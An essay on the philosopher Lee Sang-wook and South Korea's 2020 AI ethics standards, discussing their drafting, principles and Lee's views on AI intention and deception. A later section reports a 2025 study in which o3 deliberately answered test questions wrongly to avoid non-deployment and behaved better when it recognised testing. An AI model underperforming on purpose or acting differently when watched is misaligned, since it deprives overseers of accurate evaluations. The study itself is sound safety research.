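# Lee Sang-wook and South Korea's 2020 human-centred AI ethics standards

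## Lee Sang-wook and the making of the 2020 standards

South Korea's Human-centred AI Ethics Standards (사람이 중심이 되는 인공지능 윤리기준) are a voluntary national code for everyone who develops, supplies or uses artificial intelligence. The government adopted them on 23 December 2020. They set out one highest value, humanity, with three principles and ten requirements beneath it. Lee Sang-wook (이상욱), a philosopher of science at Hanyang University in Seoul, helped draft a much longer text on AI ethics for UNESCO that year, and he has also advised the Korean government. There is little evidence that he helped write the Korean standards, although this other work makes it plausible.

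Codes of this kind were already common by 2020. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had issued a recommendation on AI in May 2019, and the European Union, companies and research institutes had also published principles. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT presented its standards as part of this trend and pointed out that South Korea had taken a leading part in the OECD recommendation.

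### Lee's career and posts

Lee publishes in English as Sang Wook Yi. The name is common in Korea, and his affiliation with the Hanyang philosophy department is the surest way to tell him from others who share it. He has tenure there and a joint appointment in artificial intelligence. He works on the philosophy of science, the philosophy of technology, and the study of how science, technology and society affect one another. He was president of the Korean Society for Philosophy of Science from 2021 to 2023, after the standards were issued.

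Lee joined COMEST, UNESCO's standing commission on the ethics of scientific knowledge and technology, in 2018. COMEST produced a preliminary study on the ethics of AI in 2019, and UNESCO's drafters drew on it the following year. Lee was therefore a member of a body working on AI ethics before the Korean government set up a group to write its standards.

The Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute for the study of technology and society, published an interview with Lee, *Greatest benefit of AI is the human-machine collaboration*, on 15 December 2020. The interview introduces him as director of Hanyang's centre for the ethics, law and policy of science and technology, and as a former chairperson and committee member of the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP). It does not say when he worked with KISTEP or which committee he chaired.

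KISTEP carries out the technology assessment that South Korea's Framework Act on Science and Technology requires every year. Each assessment is a study of what a new technology may do to the economy, society, law and the environment, ideally made while there is still time to act on the findings. Lee told the Rathenau Instituut that the system began in 2003, prompted by a nanotechnology initiative the year before. He said experts, officials and KISTEP had been involving more of the public in the process since 2015.

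He explained that change through Korean political history. Governments had long worked from the top down, following what he called the information deficit model, in which officials assumed that people would accept a policy once experts had vouched for it. The democratic uprisings of the 1980s and 1990s left a strong habit of public engagement. Lee's example of what happens when a government ignores that habit was the beef protests of 2008. Up to a million people gathered by candlelight in central Seoul to oppose the return of American beef, which the government had kept out since 2003 over mad-cow disease. The imports went ahead under restrictions. Lee said officials are not always happy with public consultation, but they know that leaving people out can backfire.

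### The bodies behind the standards

The science ministry led the work on the 2020 standards and prepared the text with KISDI, the government research institute on information and communications policy. A little over a year earlier, in November 2019, KISDI and the Korea Communications Commission, the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, had issued a separate set of AI ethics principles, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's client note *과학기술정보통신부 국가 인공지능 윤리기준 발표* (2020).

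The ministry and KISDI brought the finished standards to a full meeting of the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which ranked above the ministry and answered directly to the president. "Fourth industrial revolution" was the usual name in Korean policy for the economic changes expected from AI, data and networks.

The cover of the standards carries no personal names, only the words "joint ministries" (관계부처 합동), a usual label for Korean policy papers issued in the name of several departments. The Australian National University's library files the text as Joint Ministries' *AI Ethical Standard (2020) (Korean)* (2020), whereas the OECD's *Human-Centered National Guidelines for AI Ethics* lists the science ministry alone as the responsible body. Both attributions are defensible, because the ministry and KISDI organised the work and the government as a whole put its name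 to the result.

The ministry's announcement describes no role in the standards for KISTEP, the Korean institute with which the Rathenau Instituut connects Lee. Lee's experience of technology assessment was relevant to AI ethics, but it is not evidence that he took part in the process that the ministry and KISDI ran.

### From strategy to adoption

In December 2019 the government published a national AI strategy, and one of its main tasks was to draw up ethical standards. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *사람이 중심이 되는 인공지능(AI) 윤리기준 마련* (2020), the press release that accompanied the adopted text, contains the official history of what followed.

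According to the ministry, an "AI ethics research group" (인공지능윤리연구반) of specialists in AI and in ethics started work in April 2020. The group reviewed the main existing AI ethics principles, Korean and foreign, related its findings to theoretical work in moral philosophy, and produced a draft with "AI for Humanity" as its goal. The ministry then spent three months collecting the views of experts from universities, companies and civic groups. It did not date those months, but they preceded the public draft of 27 November, so some version of the text must have existed by about the end of August.

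The public stage was much shorter. On the day the draft came out, Jo reported in *Ministry of Science and ICT Unveils 'Human-Centered' National AI Ethics Guidelines* that there would be a public hearing on 7 December, that citizens could send comments to a KISDI mailbox until 15 December, and that the presidential committee would review the revised text around the middle of the month. The committee met and adopted the standards on 23 December, 16 days after the hearing and eight days after the comment deadline.

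Public comments seem to have left the framework unchanged. The draft that Jo described already had humanity as the highest value, the same three principles, and the same ten requirements in the same order as the final version. The title did change, from "National AI Ethics Standards" to one that put people first. Individual sentences may have changed too, but the ministry did not describe its revisions or say how many comments it received. Experts and citizens had also asked for help in applying the standards. In response, the ministry promised teaching programmes and checklists for developers, suppliers and users, though the minister, Choi Ki-young, had already mentioned checklists on 27 November.

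If the framework was in place before the public saw it, the people who shaped it, none of whom the ministry identified, were the members of the research group, the officials and KISDI staff who worked with them, and perhaps some of the experts the ministry consulted before the end of November.

### The UNESCO expert group

Lee's role is clear in UNESCO's drafting, which ran through the same months. In November 2019 UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, asked Director-General Audrey Azoulay to prepare an international instrument on the ethics of AI. In March 2020 she appointed the Ad Hoc Expert Group to write it. Lee was a member of the group, which UNESCO (2020) described as 24 independent experts. Four came from each of the agency's six regions.

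The pandemic kept the group from meeting in person, so its 24 members worked online across different time zones from the end of March to the beginning of May. They had only about six weeks to agree on a text meant for the whole world. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) is dated 15 May, and UNESCO treated it as a draft for others to critique.

UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes the consultation and revision that followed. An online public consultation from June to August drew more than 800 responses. UNESCO also held virtual meetings in all its regions with more than 500 participants, and partner organisations ran workshops for roughly 500 more. Together, these produced over 50,000 comments. The experts revised their text from August to early September, and the new version is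 dated 7 September.

UNESCO called the May document the "first version" and the September document the "first draft", although this draft was the expert group's finished product. It then went to the member states for written comments, with a notice at the front warning that the text does not necessarily represent their views. The states did not adopt the UNESCO Recommendation until November 2021, so the 2020 drafts are evidence of what the experts could agree on, rather than of what governments accepted.

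Lee took part in the consultation as well as the writing. He told the Rathenau Instituut that at the Asia-Pacific meeting, Bangladesh, Singapore, the Philippines and Japan, like South Korea, wanted AI industries of their own and feared that strict rules would hold them back, but also wanted international protection against the misuse of data. In the same interview he said that none of the other 23 experts who wrote the UNESCO text with him saw broadening the technical mindset of engineers as a real priority, though this was his own chief worry about South Korea. The text should therefore not be read as a statement of Lee's own views.

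The UNESCO consultation was also much larger than the Korean one, as one would expect for a text meant for every member state. UNESCO held an open consultation for three months and could count the responses. The Korean public had less than three weeks between first seeing the draft and the deadline for comments, although the three months with experts had come before that.

### The evidence on Lee's role in Korea

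The case for Lee's involvement in the Korean standards rests mostly on one sentence in the Rathenau Instituut's profile, that he "played an important role in advising the Korean Ministry of Science and Technology". This is good evidence that he advised the government on science policy, but poor evidence that he worked on the standards. The sentence gives no date or topic for the advice, and the ministry's name is not quite right for 2020, though that may be loose translation. It also directly follows the description of his work at KISTEP, so it could refer at least as naturally to advice on technology assessment as to advice on an ethics code.

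If anything, the timing of the interview suggests that Lee was not involved in making the standards. It appeared on the last day for public comments, when the draft had been out for 18 days. Lee talked at some length about Korean AI policy and the government's attempt to balance innovation with regulation, but he never brought up the standards. He may have given the interview weeks earlier, before the draft was public, or he may not have been asked about it.

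His later writing deserves more weight. In 2024 the Korean National Commission for UNESCO published Lee's policy brief, *유네스코 「인공지능 윤리 권고」 이행을 위한 한국의 ‘준비도 평가’ 및 ‘윤리 영향 평가’* (Yi 2024), which reviewed how far South Korea had carried out the UNESCO Recommendation. The 2020 standards fall within that subject. Lee wrote that government-led discussion of AI ethics principles had begun in South Korea at almost the same time as the drafting of the Recommendation, and he partly credited this early start for the country's good record. He did not claim any part in that discussion. He introduced the government's current work on ethical impact assessment with "as far as the author can tell" (필자가 파악하기에는), which suggests that he was watching that work from outside.

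This may not mean much, because people who write policy briefs often leave out their own part in the events they describe, and the phrase concerns the government's 2024 projects, not the drafting in 2020. The brief does document one contact between Lee and KISDI. Lee thanks Moon Aram, a KISDI researcher, for comments on an interim presentation, but that presentation took place in June 2024, three and a half years after the government adopted the standards.

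The ministry named no members of the research group, so the absence of Lee's name is very weak evidence that he did not belong to it. He would have been an obvious person to invite to the group and to the expert consultation that followed, because he was a philosopher of technology who was drafting an international text on the same subject in the same months. But this does not show that he took part in either, since South Korea had other ethicists who could have been chosen.

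There might also have been an indirect route through the UNESCO text. The expert group's May version was open for public comment from June, while the Korean draft was taking shape. The research group's job was to study the leading international principles, so its members could easily have read it. But the Ministry of Science and ICT mentioned the OECD and the European Union as background to the standards and did not mention UNESCO. Yi described South Korea's work on AI ethics since 2020 as independent, with UNESCO's tools serving as a reference for the later impact assessments. Similar wording would not show that one text came from the other, because both drew on the same earlier principles.

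A membership list for the research group, a programme for the hearing of 7 December, or a KISDI project report with named contributors would settle whether Lee was involved. Unless his name appears in a document of that kind, no principle or phrase in the 2020 standards can fairly be attributed to him.

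## What the standards say and what "human-centred" means

The 2020 standards have four pages of text after the cover page, consisting of a preface, the principles and requirements, and an appendix on the status of AI, the people the standards apply to and the practical steps that should follow. The preface defines the highest value, humanity (인간성). Under the definition in the text that the Ministry of Science and ICT released, AI should be useful to people, and it should preserve and cultivate the character peculiar to human beings instead of damaging it.

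The rest of the passage is broader and less distinctive. AI should not harm anyone's mind or body. It should help individuals to live well and be happy, reduce social inequality and move society in a good direction. People should use it for its given purpose and by ethical means.

The "humanity" in "AI for Humanity" translates 인간성, which means something closer to human nature or humaneness than to humankind. The drafters used a different word, 인류, for humankind in the principles on the common good and on technology. An AI system could therefore make people healthier and richer and still not be "for humanity" in this sense if it also made them crueller.

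The drafters did not list the human traits they had in mind, and the three principles and ten requirements do not mention human character again. A developer trying to follow that half of the definition would find rules on privacy, bias and safety, but nothing on whether a homework assistant, for example, makes pupils lazier.

### The three principles

The principle of human dignity is based on the claim that humans are living beings with bodies and reason, and that their value cannot be exchanged for that of a machine made for human use, including AI. People should therefore develop and use AI only in ways that do not harm human life or mental and physical health, and they should make it safe and robust.

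The principle of the common good begins with the idea that a society pursues the well-being and happiness of as many people as possible. Under the principle, developers and users should also guarantee access for vulnerable people whom an information society tends to leave out. This makes the principle less utilitarian than its opening sounds, because a policy that merely maximised the number of happy people could easily neglect this group. AI for the public benefit should also raise the welfare of humankind as a whole.

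The remaining principle is that technology should be fit for its purpose (기술의 합목적성), which Han translated as "technological purposiveness" in *Government Establishes 'AI Ethics Guidelines' Outlining AI Development and Utilization Directions*. The purpose is to be a tool that human life needs, and people must also pursue it ethically. Under this principle, people should also encourage AI development that serves human life and prosperity.

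This principle seems to have changed between the November draft and the adopted text. In Shin & Kim's summary of the draft, the purpose and instrumental value of AI technology followed from its users' aims and intentions, although the technology also had to help people in the end. The final version drops the reference to users' aims and adds a demand for an ethical process. That is an improvement, because if fitness for purpose meant fitness for whatever the user wants, a well-made stalking tool would pass that part of the test. Some of the difference may come from the law firm's paraphrase, but the firm is unlikely to have invented the reference to users.

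### The ten requirements

This table's grouping of the ten requirements under the three principles is an interpretation. The government did not assign requirements to principles.

| Principle | Requirement | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Human rights | Respect the rights that everyone holds equally, including those in international human rights law, and uphold democratic values; do not infringe rights or freedoms |
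| | Privacy | Protect privacy at every stage; try to minimise the misuse of personal information |
| | No harm | Do not use AI to harm people directly or indirectly; try to prepare for risks and bad outcomes |
| | Safety | Try to prevent potential dangers; try to give users a means of control when there is an obvious error or infringement |
| Common good | Diversity | Reflect the variety of users; minimise bias by sex, age, disability, region, race, religion or country; guarantee access for vulnerable groups; try to spread the benefits to everyone |
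| | Public benefit | Use AI for the common interest of humankind as well as for private happiness; provide education that increases its good effects and reduces the bad ones |
| | Solidarity | Maintain solidarity between groups; give due consideration to future generations; guarantee a fair chance to take part; try to cooperate internationally |
| Fitness for purpose | Data management | Use data only for its intended purpose; manage its quality and risks so as to minimise bias |
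| | Accountability | Settle who is responsible, so as to limit damage; make clear how responsibility divides among designers and developers, service providers and users |
| | Transparency | Try to reach a level of transparency and explainability that suits the situation, allowing for conflicts with other principles; tell people in advance how a product uses AI and what the risks are |

Some of these placements are arguable. Safety could go under fitness for purpose, but the dignity principle already has a sentence on safe and robust systems. Data management fits under purpose because its main rule is that nobody should use data outside its intended purpose, though that rule also protects privacy.

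The ten requirements vary in how strongly they are worded. Of their 22 sentences, eight call only for effort (노력), including both sentences on safety, although the dignity principle requires people to make AI safe and robust. There are three flat prohibitions: on infringing rights and freedoms, on using AI to harm people, and on using data for anything other than its purpose. Han's English report described the prohibition on harm as covering uses that "directly harm humans", but the Korean wording also includes indirect harm.

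### Everyone, every field, no compulsion

The standards address everyone, from public bodies and companies to ordinary users, so most of the requirements are not assigned to a particular group. "Minimise bias" is a clear instruction to an engineer choosing training data but means almost nothing to a pensioner talking to a smart speaker. Only the accountability requirement distinguishes between designers and developers, service providers, and users, and even that requirement is to work out who is responsible for what. The ministry left the rest to the checklists it had promised for each group.

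The standards apply across industries, and the ministry expected them to lead to more detailed rules for particular fields. It also wanted the document to be a "platform", meaning a text that the government would keep revising as new ethical questions came up.

The Ministry of Science and ICT called this voluntary code a moral and self-regulatory norm, in contrast to binding laws or directives. It wanted to respect companies' autonomy, encourage technical progress and keep the discussion of ethics flexible. In the preface, the government also made it an aim not to restrict AI research or industry growth, or unfairly burden companies that pursue legitimate profit.

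A promise of no unfair burden still allows some burden, so a company that has to pay for bias testing cannot call the burden unfair merely because testing costs money. According to the OECD's register of national policies, the commercial reasoning behind the standards is that ethics wins public trust in AI, and trust helps a young industry grow. That reasoning is sound as long as trustworthy conduct is profitable. When it is not, a voluntary code leaves little more than conscience and reputation to restrain a company. Although the code was voluntary, Shin & Kim told clients in the AI business that the November draft set principles they had to observe, and advised them to prepare measures such as checklists.

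### Conflicts without a fixed order

The preface ends with a clause on possible conflicts among the principles and requirements. Because the right way to resolve a conflict may depend on the situation, the government set no fixed order of priority among the principles. It recommended that the people affected by a decision, directly or indirectly, keep discussing it until they find a compromise or a solution. The government made the same choice in the 2026 principles.

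The drafters had good reason to want this flexibility. Suppose a bank's AI system rejects a loan application and the applicant asks why. A full explanation would serve transparency, but it might compare the applicant with earlier borrowers and so could compromise their privacy. It would be foolish to decide in advance that either principle should always take priority in such cases.

Transparency is the only requirement that includes an instruction to allow for conflicts with other principles. This puts it at a slight disadvantage, because a company that wants to disclose less can cite that instruction.

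Humanity, the highest value in the standards, cannot settle such conflicts either. Its definition covers health, individual happiness, equality and the public interest, so both sides in most disputes can appeal to it.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) also leaves conflicts to judgement in context, but the outcome must comply with human rights, and any restriction of those rights must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. The Korean clause sets no such limit. Read by itself, the human-rights requirement would provide one, because it prohibits infringements outright, but the clause covers conflicts among requirements as well as principles and has no exemption for human rights.

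The law applies whatever a voluntary code contains, so the lack of minimum requirements matters mostly where a practice is legal but hurts people with little power. Those people are supposed to have a place in the discussion, but the clause includes nothing on who should convene it or what should happen if the parties cannot agree.

### AI as a means

According to the appendix, "AI for Humanity" explicitly makes AI a means for human beings, but does not stand for "human species-centrism" or human selfishness. The standards also neither presuppose strong AI nor treat AI as an independent person. The drafters described strong AI as sentient, self-aware and able to really think and act.

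The drafters did not define species-centrism, which is usually the view that human interests count for more simply because they are human. The standards reject this view and call AI a mere means in the same sentence. The two claims are compatible if AI has no feelings and is not a person, because using it as a means then wrongs nobody, and people need no special privilege for their species to justify doing so.

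The standards do not presuppose strong AI, which is different from denying that it could exist. If someone built a sentient system, the claim that AI is only a means would need a new justification. The obvious place to look for one is the dignity principle, which ties the special value of humans to their being living beings with bodies and reason. But reason cannot be essential if newborn babies and people with severe dementia have full dignity, as the drafters surely intended. If a living human body is enough, the position is hard to distinguish from species-centrism.

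The standards can be partly defended, because the dignity principle rules out exchanging human value for the value of a machine but still allows a sentient machine to have some value. However, the principle on technology would still require that machine to be a tool, and the standards offer no way to reconcile the two. The drafters could fairly answer that they were writing for the AI of 2020 and expected later revisions.

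### An invented case

Imagine that a city lends a talking care robot to a widow in her eighties. Over three years she gives it a name, tells it about her late husband and gradually stops going to the senior centre. The supplier now wants to withdraw the model and erase its memory.

Given what the appendix assumes about AI, the robot itself has no claim to be kept running, but the widow has a claim to keep it running because the dignity principle protects her mental health and losing the robot may hurt her badly. Giving weight to her attachment but not to the robot itself seems right if the robot has no feelings, and this conclusion doesn't depend on species-centrism.

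Honesty towards her is harder. Under the transparency requirement, the city and the supplier should have told her at the start how the robot uses AI and what the risks are, surely including dependence on it. But reminding her every evening that nobody is listening would be cruel. The value of humanity doesn't settle the question either, because the robot may have kept her talkative and warm, or it may have replaced people who would otherwise have visited. Since the standards set no fixed order of priority, she, her family, the care workers, the city and the supplier should talk it through. That is a sensible procedure, but the supplier can end the service before they finish.

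Suppose her grandson hits the robot for fun while it begs him to stop. He may be learning to enjoy cruelty, so the half of the definition about human character gives a reason to object, even though he does not wrong the robot. Kant argued similarly that a person who is cruel to animals becomes harder towards other people. The standards can therefore support limits on how people treat machines without giving machines any moral standing, and this may be the best use for a phrase that otherwise adds nothing.

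The widow also has a dog, and the robot's high-pitched sensors drive it frantic. The dog, unlike the robot, can certainly suffer, but the standards' principles and requirements protect it only as something the widow cares about. They contain no duty towards animals or ecosystems. The closest they come is due consideration for future generations under solidarity, which most naturally means future generations of people. The denial of species-centrism therefore holds up fairly well for present-day AI, but nothing in the standards supports it for animals, where the accusation has more force.

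### The dispute in the UNESCO expert group

According to Lee's commentary on the UNESCO Recommendation, a minority of the expert group drafting it wanted to leave room for AI to have some moral or institutional standing, but legal experts objected. The text kept a softened human-centredness, in which people come first but ecosystems matter too. Lee was reporting colleagues' arguments, so the commentary alone doesn't show that Lee held either position.

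Moral standing would mean that an AI system's interests count for their own sake. Institutional standing is a more modest idea, because companies already have legal rights and duties without having feelings. Someone could therefore favour it for AI without taking a position on whether machines can be conscious. Lawyers would probably worry most about responsibility. If a machine could be liable for damage, its maker could shift the blame to it, and the machine, unlike a company, would have no assets to compensate the victim.

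UNESCO's published texts fit Lee's account of the outcome, though they don't record the argument. In the May 2020 version, UNESCO's experts put human dignity first in their list of values and made environmental protection a separate value. Another value, "living in harmony", included harmony between people and nature, but the stated reason was that conflict would harm "humankind as a collective".

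The experts also wrote that AI could in the long term challenge humans' "special sense of experience and consciousness", though this was "not yet the case". That sentence is about how humans see themselves and doesn't attribute consciousness to machines, so it doesn't show the minority's influence. The text adopted in 2021 replaced "consciousness" with "agency" and dropped the remark that this had not yet happened. The new wording fits the fact that AI systems already make decisions that people used to make, and it avoids the question of whether any machine is conscious.

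The adopted UNESCO text is more explicit about nature. Its stated aim was to make AI work for the good of "humanity, individuals, societies and the environment and ecosystems", and its preamble lists animal welfare among the things that AI may affect. Member states had reviewed the text by then, so some of this may not be the experts' work. The definition of an "AI actor" covers natural and legal persons, and the examples are all people or organisations. The UNESCO text therefore takes some notice of animals like the widow's dog, but her robot would be no better off under it than under the Korean standards.

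The Korean drafters took much the same view of AI as UNESCO but said far less about nature. They rejected species-centrism in an appendix, whereas UNESCO included ecosystems in its aims. No known document links the appendix to the dispute in the expert group. The Korean government added sustainability as a value in the 2026 principles, but this means the sustainability of humankind, with the environment valued as one of the foundations of human life.

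## How Lee explains AI ethics

When Lee explains AI ethics to Korean readers, he starts with the word "ethics". Its usual Korean translation, 윤리, suggests personal right and wrong, such as whether someone lies or cheats. An engineer who hears that AI needs 윤리 could easily conclude that being decent and meaning no harm is enough. Lee responds that "ethics" in the international debate covers much more than individual conduct.

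### Ethics as weighing values

Lee reasons that every society holds several conflicting values. Personal decency can't settle the conflicts, because decent people disagree about how much privacy to give up for safety, or how much growth to give up for fairness. AI ethics therefore has to include weighing values against each other and building institutions that can do this and act on the result.

Lee is right about the international usage. UNESCO listed AI's effects on the environment, ecosystems and "the human mind", as well as on education, the sciences, culture and communication, in the preamble to its Recommendation. According to Lee's 2024 policy brief, the indicators that UNESCO uses to review a country's readiness in AI ethics include its labour market and its computing capacity, though a shortage of computing power would not ordinarily be called a failure of 윤리 (ethics).

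The contrast between the languages probably lies in everyday associations, since Korean philosophers also use 윤리 in the wide sense. Hong Ye-ri's 2024 article on teaching AI dilemmas in philosophy classes, *인공지능 딜레마 철학교육에서 다루기*, starts from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's view that AI ethics concerns changes in society and the economy as well as in individual lives.

A concept this broad may be too vague to use. In *수학적 추상화가 유발하는 인공지능 오작동*, Park Wook-ju (2023) cites Luke Munn, a digital culture researcher who argued in the 2022 paper "The Uselessness of AI Ethics" that the field has vague goals, ignores the AI industry's interests, and lacks the technical knowledge to say anything applicable to real systems. Park agrees that ethicists should offer insights that engineers can put into practice.

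The complaint about vagueness applies to Lee's account, because "weigh the values" gives no guidance until someone decides how much each value weighs. The 2020 standards have the same problem, since they don't rank their principles in a fixed order. Lee's best reply is that institutions make vague values definite over time, as courts have done with "reasonable care" case by case, but this works only if some institution has the authority to decide.

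The complaint about industry applies less to Lee. He told the Rathenau Instituut that Koreans resent American technology companies for collecting user data and giving little back, and that South Korea sympathises with African countries on data sovereignty. But he added that Korean start-ups were expanding into South-East Asia, Europe and South America, where international rules aimed at Facebook and Google would also bind them. He was describing a conflict between values and interests, and he did not claim that good character would resolve it.

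### An unfamiliar intelligence

Lee calls AI an "unfamiliar" intelligence because its output looks intended although no intention lies behind it. Until recently, a fluent letter or a lifelike portrait could only come from a person who meant something by it. People therefore learned to infer intentions from what they saw and read, a habit that rarely misled them until they applied it to AI output.

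One of Lee's examples is an argument that the English clergyman William Paley made in 1802. Paley said that anyone who found a watch on a heath would infer a watchmaker from the way its parts work together, and that living things must have a designer for the same reason. The inference is sound for watches because we know how they are made, but it fails for living things because natural selection can produce what looks like design without a designer. So when something came about in an unfamiliar way, the appearance of purpose is weak evidence of purpose.

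His other example is the Next Rembrandt, a 2016 project backed by the Dutch bank ING and Microsoft. The team used software to analyse Rembrandt's paintings, generated a new portrait in his style and 3D-printed it to imitate the texture of paint. A viewer may wonder why the painter gave the sitter that expression, but no painter chose it. The software generated the face from patterns in how Rembrandt typically painted faces.

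Both examples still involve some intention. The watch has a maker, and the people behind the portrait decided that it should show a bearded man in dark clothes and a hat. Lee's claim is true of the software by itself, but the team meant to produce the portrait, even if nobody planned each stroke.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has made a similar argument. Shin Sang-kyu (2024), a philosopher at Ewha Womans University, summarises it in the slides *인공지능의 위협과 도전*. Chiang argues that ChatGPT can easily be made to say it is pleased to meet you but feels no pleasure, whereas a dog or a baby can show pleasure without words. He also regards art as a series of choices, and argues that a novelist who lets AI choose the words will get an average of other writers' choices or an imitation of one writer's.

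Shin also uses the phrase "unfamiliar intelligence" (낯선 지능), but because people have no experience of living with their intellectual equals. The nearest case Shin offers is the Neanderthals, who died out about 30,000 years ago. If AI had intentions, it would still be unfamiliar in Shin's sense but not in Lee's.

This makes Lee's version easier to attack, because if AI is so unlike us, it is hard to be sure that it has no intentions. Chiang's point about pleasure doesn't settle the matter, since a system might have goals without having feelings. Some philosophers think that to have an intention is just to hold on to a goal, plan steps towards it and change the plan when something gets in the way. Software that copies Rembrandt's brushwork doesn't do this, but AI agents that work through long tasks at least appear to, so the claim that no intention lies behind AI output needs more defence now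 than when Lee first made it.

Lee also warns against taking chatbots for friends. A chatbot can write warm messages to millions of people without giving anything up, whereas a friend's warmth is worth having partly because friends give something up for it. This reason for the warning doesn't depend on the hard question about intentions. In the 2026 principles, the Korean government came to share part of this concern, naming excessive dependence on AI and the weakening of human autonomy as the main worries for individuals.

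But a mistaken belief about the chatbot may not be the main problem. Many people who talk to one every night know that it is a program, just as readers know that the characters they love are invented. A clear label would correct the mistake, but someone who accepts that the chatbot is a program and still stops seeing other people needs a different kind of help.

### Whether AI can deceive

Around 2021, Lee wrote that AI cannot deceive people. This follows from his view that AI is an intelligence without intentions, since deceiving people means trying to make them believe something false, and trying requires an intention. Lee wrote this before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. At the time, few people had used a system that could hold a long conversation, let alone one that could carry out a plan.

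Many AI errors still fit Lee's claim. Kim Seong-beom (김성범, 2025), a professor at Korea University, argued in March 2025 that hallucinations, the false answers that language models present as fact, involve no intention to distort what the model knows. Kim compared the model to a professor who likes to show off and makes up a plausible answer when asked about an unfamiliar subject. The comparison weakens Kim's point, because such a professor does mislead people about how much he knows. Still, a model that has no right answer available is making an error, and it would be odd to call every error a deception.

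Evidence from AI developers and evaluators in 2025 is harder to fit with Lee's explanation. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint study by the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) tested models for "covert actions" such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly in a test. OpenAI's o3 model took such actions in about 13% of cases. In one scenario, o3 learned from a document it came across that a model would not be deployed if it did too well on a chemistry test. It then concluded in its written reasoning that it should get some of the questions wrong.

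The researchers built these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so 13% is not an estimate of how often o3 misleads ordinary users. After they trained the model against covert actions, the rate fell to 0.4%. Some of that fall may have occurred because the models often recognised that they were being tested and behaved better when they did.

The important difference between the chemistry case and a hallucination is that the model could answer correctly but gave wrong answers because of what the examiners would conclude from them.

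Lee could reply that o3 did not deceive anyone because it had no intention in the full sense. He may be right, but his claim would then be true by definition and would no longer help anyone decide whether to trust what a model writes. Biologists say that a plover deceives a fox when it drags a healthy wing to lead the fox away from its nest. They don't first have to prove that the plover has intentions, and the fox is misled either way. Lee's statement might be true as a claim about minds, but it is false as a claim about what AI systems can do to people's beliefs.

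A more useful defence of Lee would be that people use AI to deceive each other. If a company gives its chatbot a girl's name and has it plead with customers not to cancel, the company is the deceiver, which fits a human-centred view of blame. This defence doesn't cover o3's answers on the chemistry test, though, because o3's developers did not want it to hide what it could do. They are still responsible for the model, roughly as an owner is responsible for a dog that bites, but it would be wrong to say they were lying through it.

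In the 2024 brief, Lee shifted his emphasis towards the user and neither repeated nor withdrew the claim about deception. He wrote that ChatGPT's hallucinations and toxic output had shown why users need to understand AI, and that schools should teach pupils to examine its output critically. This advice works well against hallucinations, which a careful reader can often catch by looking things up, but it would do less against a system that answers differently when somebody is checking.

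### The teenage delinquency project

Lee worried that the technical mindset of Korean engineers and officials turns social problems into optimisation problems. As an example, he told the Rathenau Instituut about a research project the Korean government had started to reduce teenage delinquency. He didn't name the project or the researchers, so his account is hard to check.

According to Lee, the researchers collected data on how teenagers ate, slept and exercised, and on where they spent their time. They put this data into an AI system and asked what could lower delinquency. One option they pursued was to minimise the hours teenagers were awake after midnight, on the theory that those who stay up late are more likely to break the law and fall into bad habits. Lee accepted this as a hypothesis, but he said that it needed good social research to verify it and that the engineers had simply optimised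 a common-sense notion. Nobody put the results into practice.

The theory can be wrong even if the data are perfect. In an invented group of 1,000 teenagers, 200 come from homes with serious conflict. Those 200 are more likely than the others to stay up late and to offend, but their bedtime doesn't affect whether they offend.

| | Up after midnight | Asleep by midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Homes with serious conflict | 30 of 150 offend (20%) | 10 of 50 offend (20%) |
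| Other homes | 4 of 200 offend (2%) | 12 of 600 offend (2%) |
| All teenagers | 34 of 350 offend (9.7%) | 22 of 650 offend (3.4%) |

Overall, the teenagers who stay up are nearly three times as likely to offend, and an AI system would certainly find this pattern. Yet sending them all to bed would prevent no offences, and it might even do harm if some were out late to escape a violent parent. A more powerful AI system would be better at getting them to bed, but it still wouldn't prevent any offences by doing so.

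An engineer could fairly object that this is a criticism of bad research rather than of optimisation. Social scientists choose the wrong variable too. The problem could be corrected by a trial that changes some teenagers' bedtimes and compares them with the rest, which is itself a technical method. Optimisation also has an advantage over ordinary policymaking, because officials have to write down exactly what they are trying to achieve, so others can criticise it.

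A trial could show whether earlier bedtimes reduce delinquency, but not what should count as delinquency or how much of a teenager's freedom is worth giving up to prevent one theft. Lee's argument holds up where he says that someone has to decide which variable to optimise, and that problems of this sort involve "political and social choices". He didn't reject AI for social problems altogether, and he praised self-driving cars, which he thought could react faster and more objectively than human drivers. But he feared that success in areas like driving would lead people to trust AI with every hard problem, including social conflicts.

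Lee thought the habit might be slightly characteristic of South Korea. He said the other UNESCO experts recognised the tension but did not seem to have an example from their own countries. Hong, however, mentions an American case in which the choice of variable has much the same problem as the choice of midnight. American courts have used software called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its developers could not observe reoffending directly and had to rely on records such as arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol.

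The project came before the 2020 standards, but it can still be judged by their ten requirements. Privacy is the most obviously relevant, because the data covered where teenagers went and how they slept. Under data management, a reviewer would ask whether the records had been collected for another purpose. A curfew based on the results would come under human rights because it would restrict teenagers' freedom, and the no-harm and accountability requirements would also apply if it caused harm.

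But the researchers could have met most of these requirements and still made the mistake that bothered Lee. They could have obtained consent from every family, stored the data securely and fully explained the system, but optimised the wrong thing. Good data management would not have helped, because even accurate, unbiased data may not show that late nights cause crime. The ten requirements do not include testing the assumption behind the goal.

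### Who should choose the goal

If choosing the variable is a political choice, the people affected by the result should have a say. Lee's own argument for public participation is more practical: he said that pushing science and technology on people too hard has harmful social consequences. He admitted that his example, the 2008 beef protests, was not about the impact of technology.

The protests are good evidence that ignoring people can have serious consequences, but weaker evidence that consulting them leads to better decisions, because they show only what happened when the government didn't consult. The crowds may also have been wrong about the beef, since the risk of catching a disease from it was very small. A defender of the information deficit model could say that the public needed a better explanation. Lee would presumably answer that nobody believes explanations from a government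 they don't trust, which is plausible given the political history he described.

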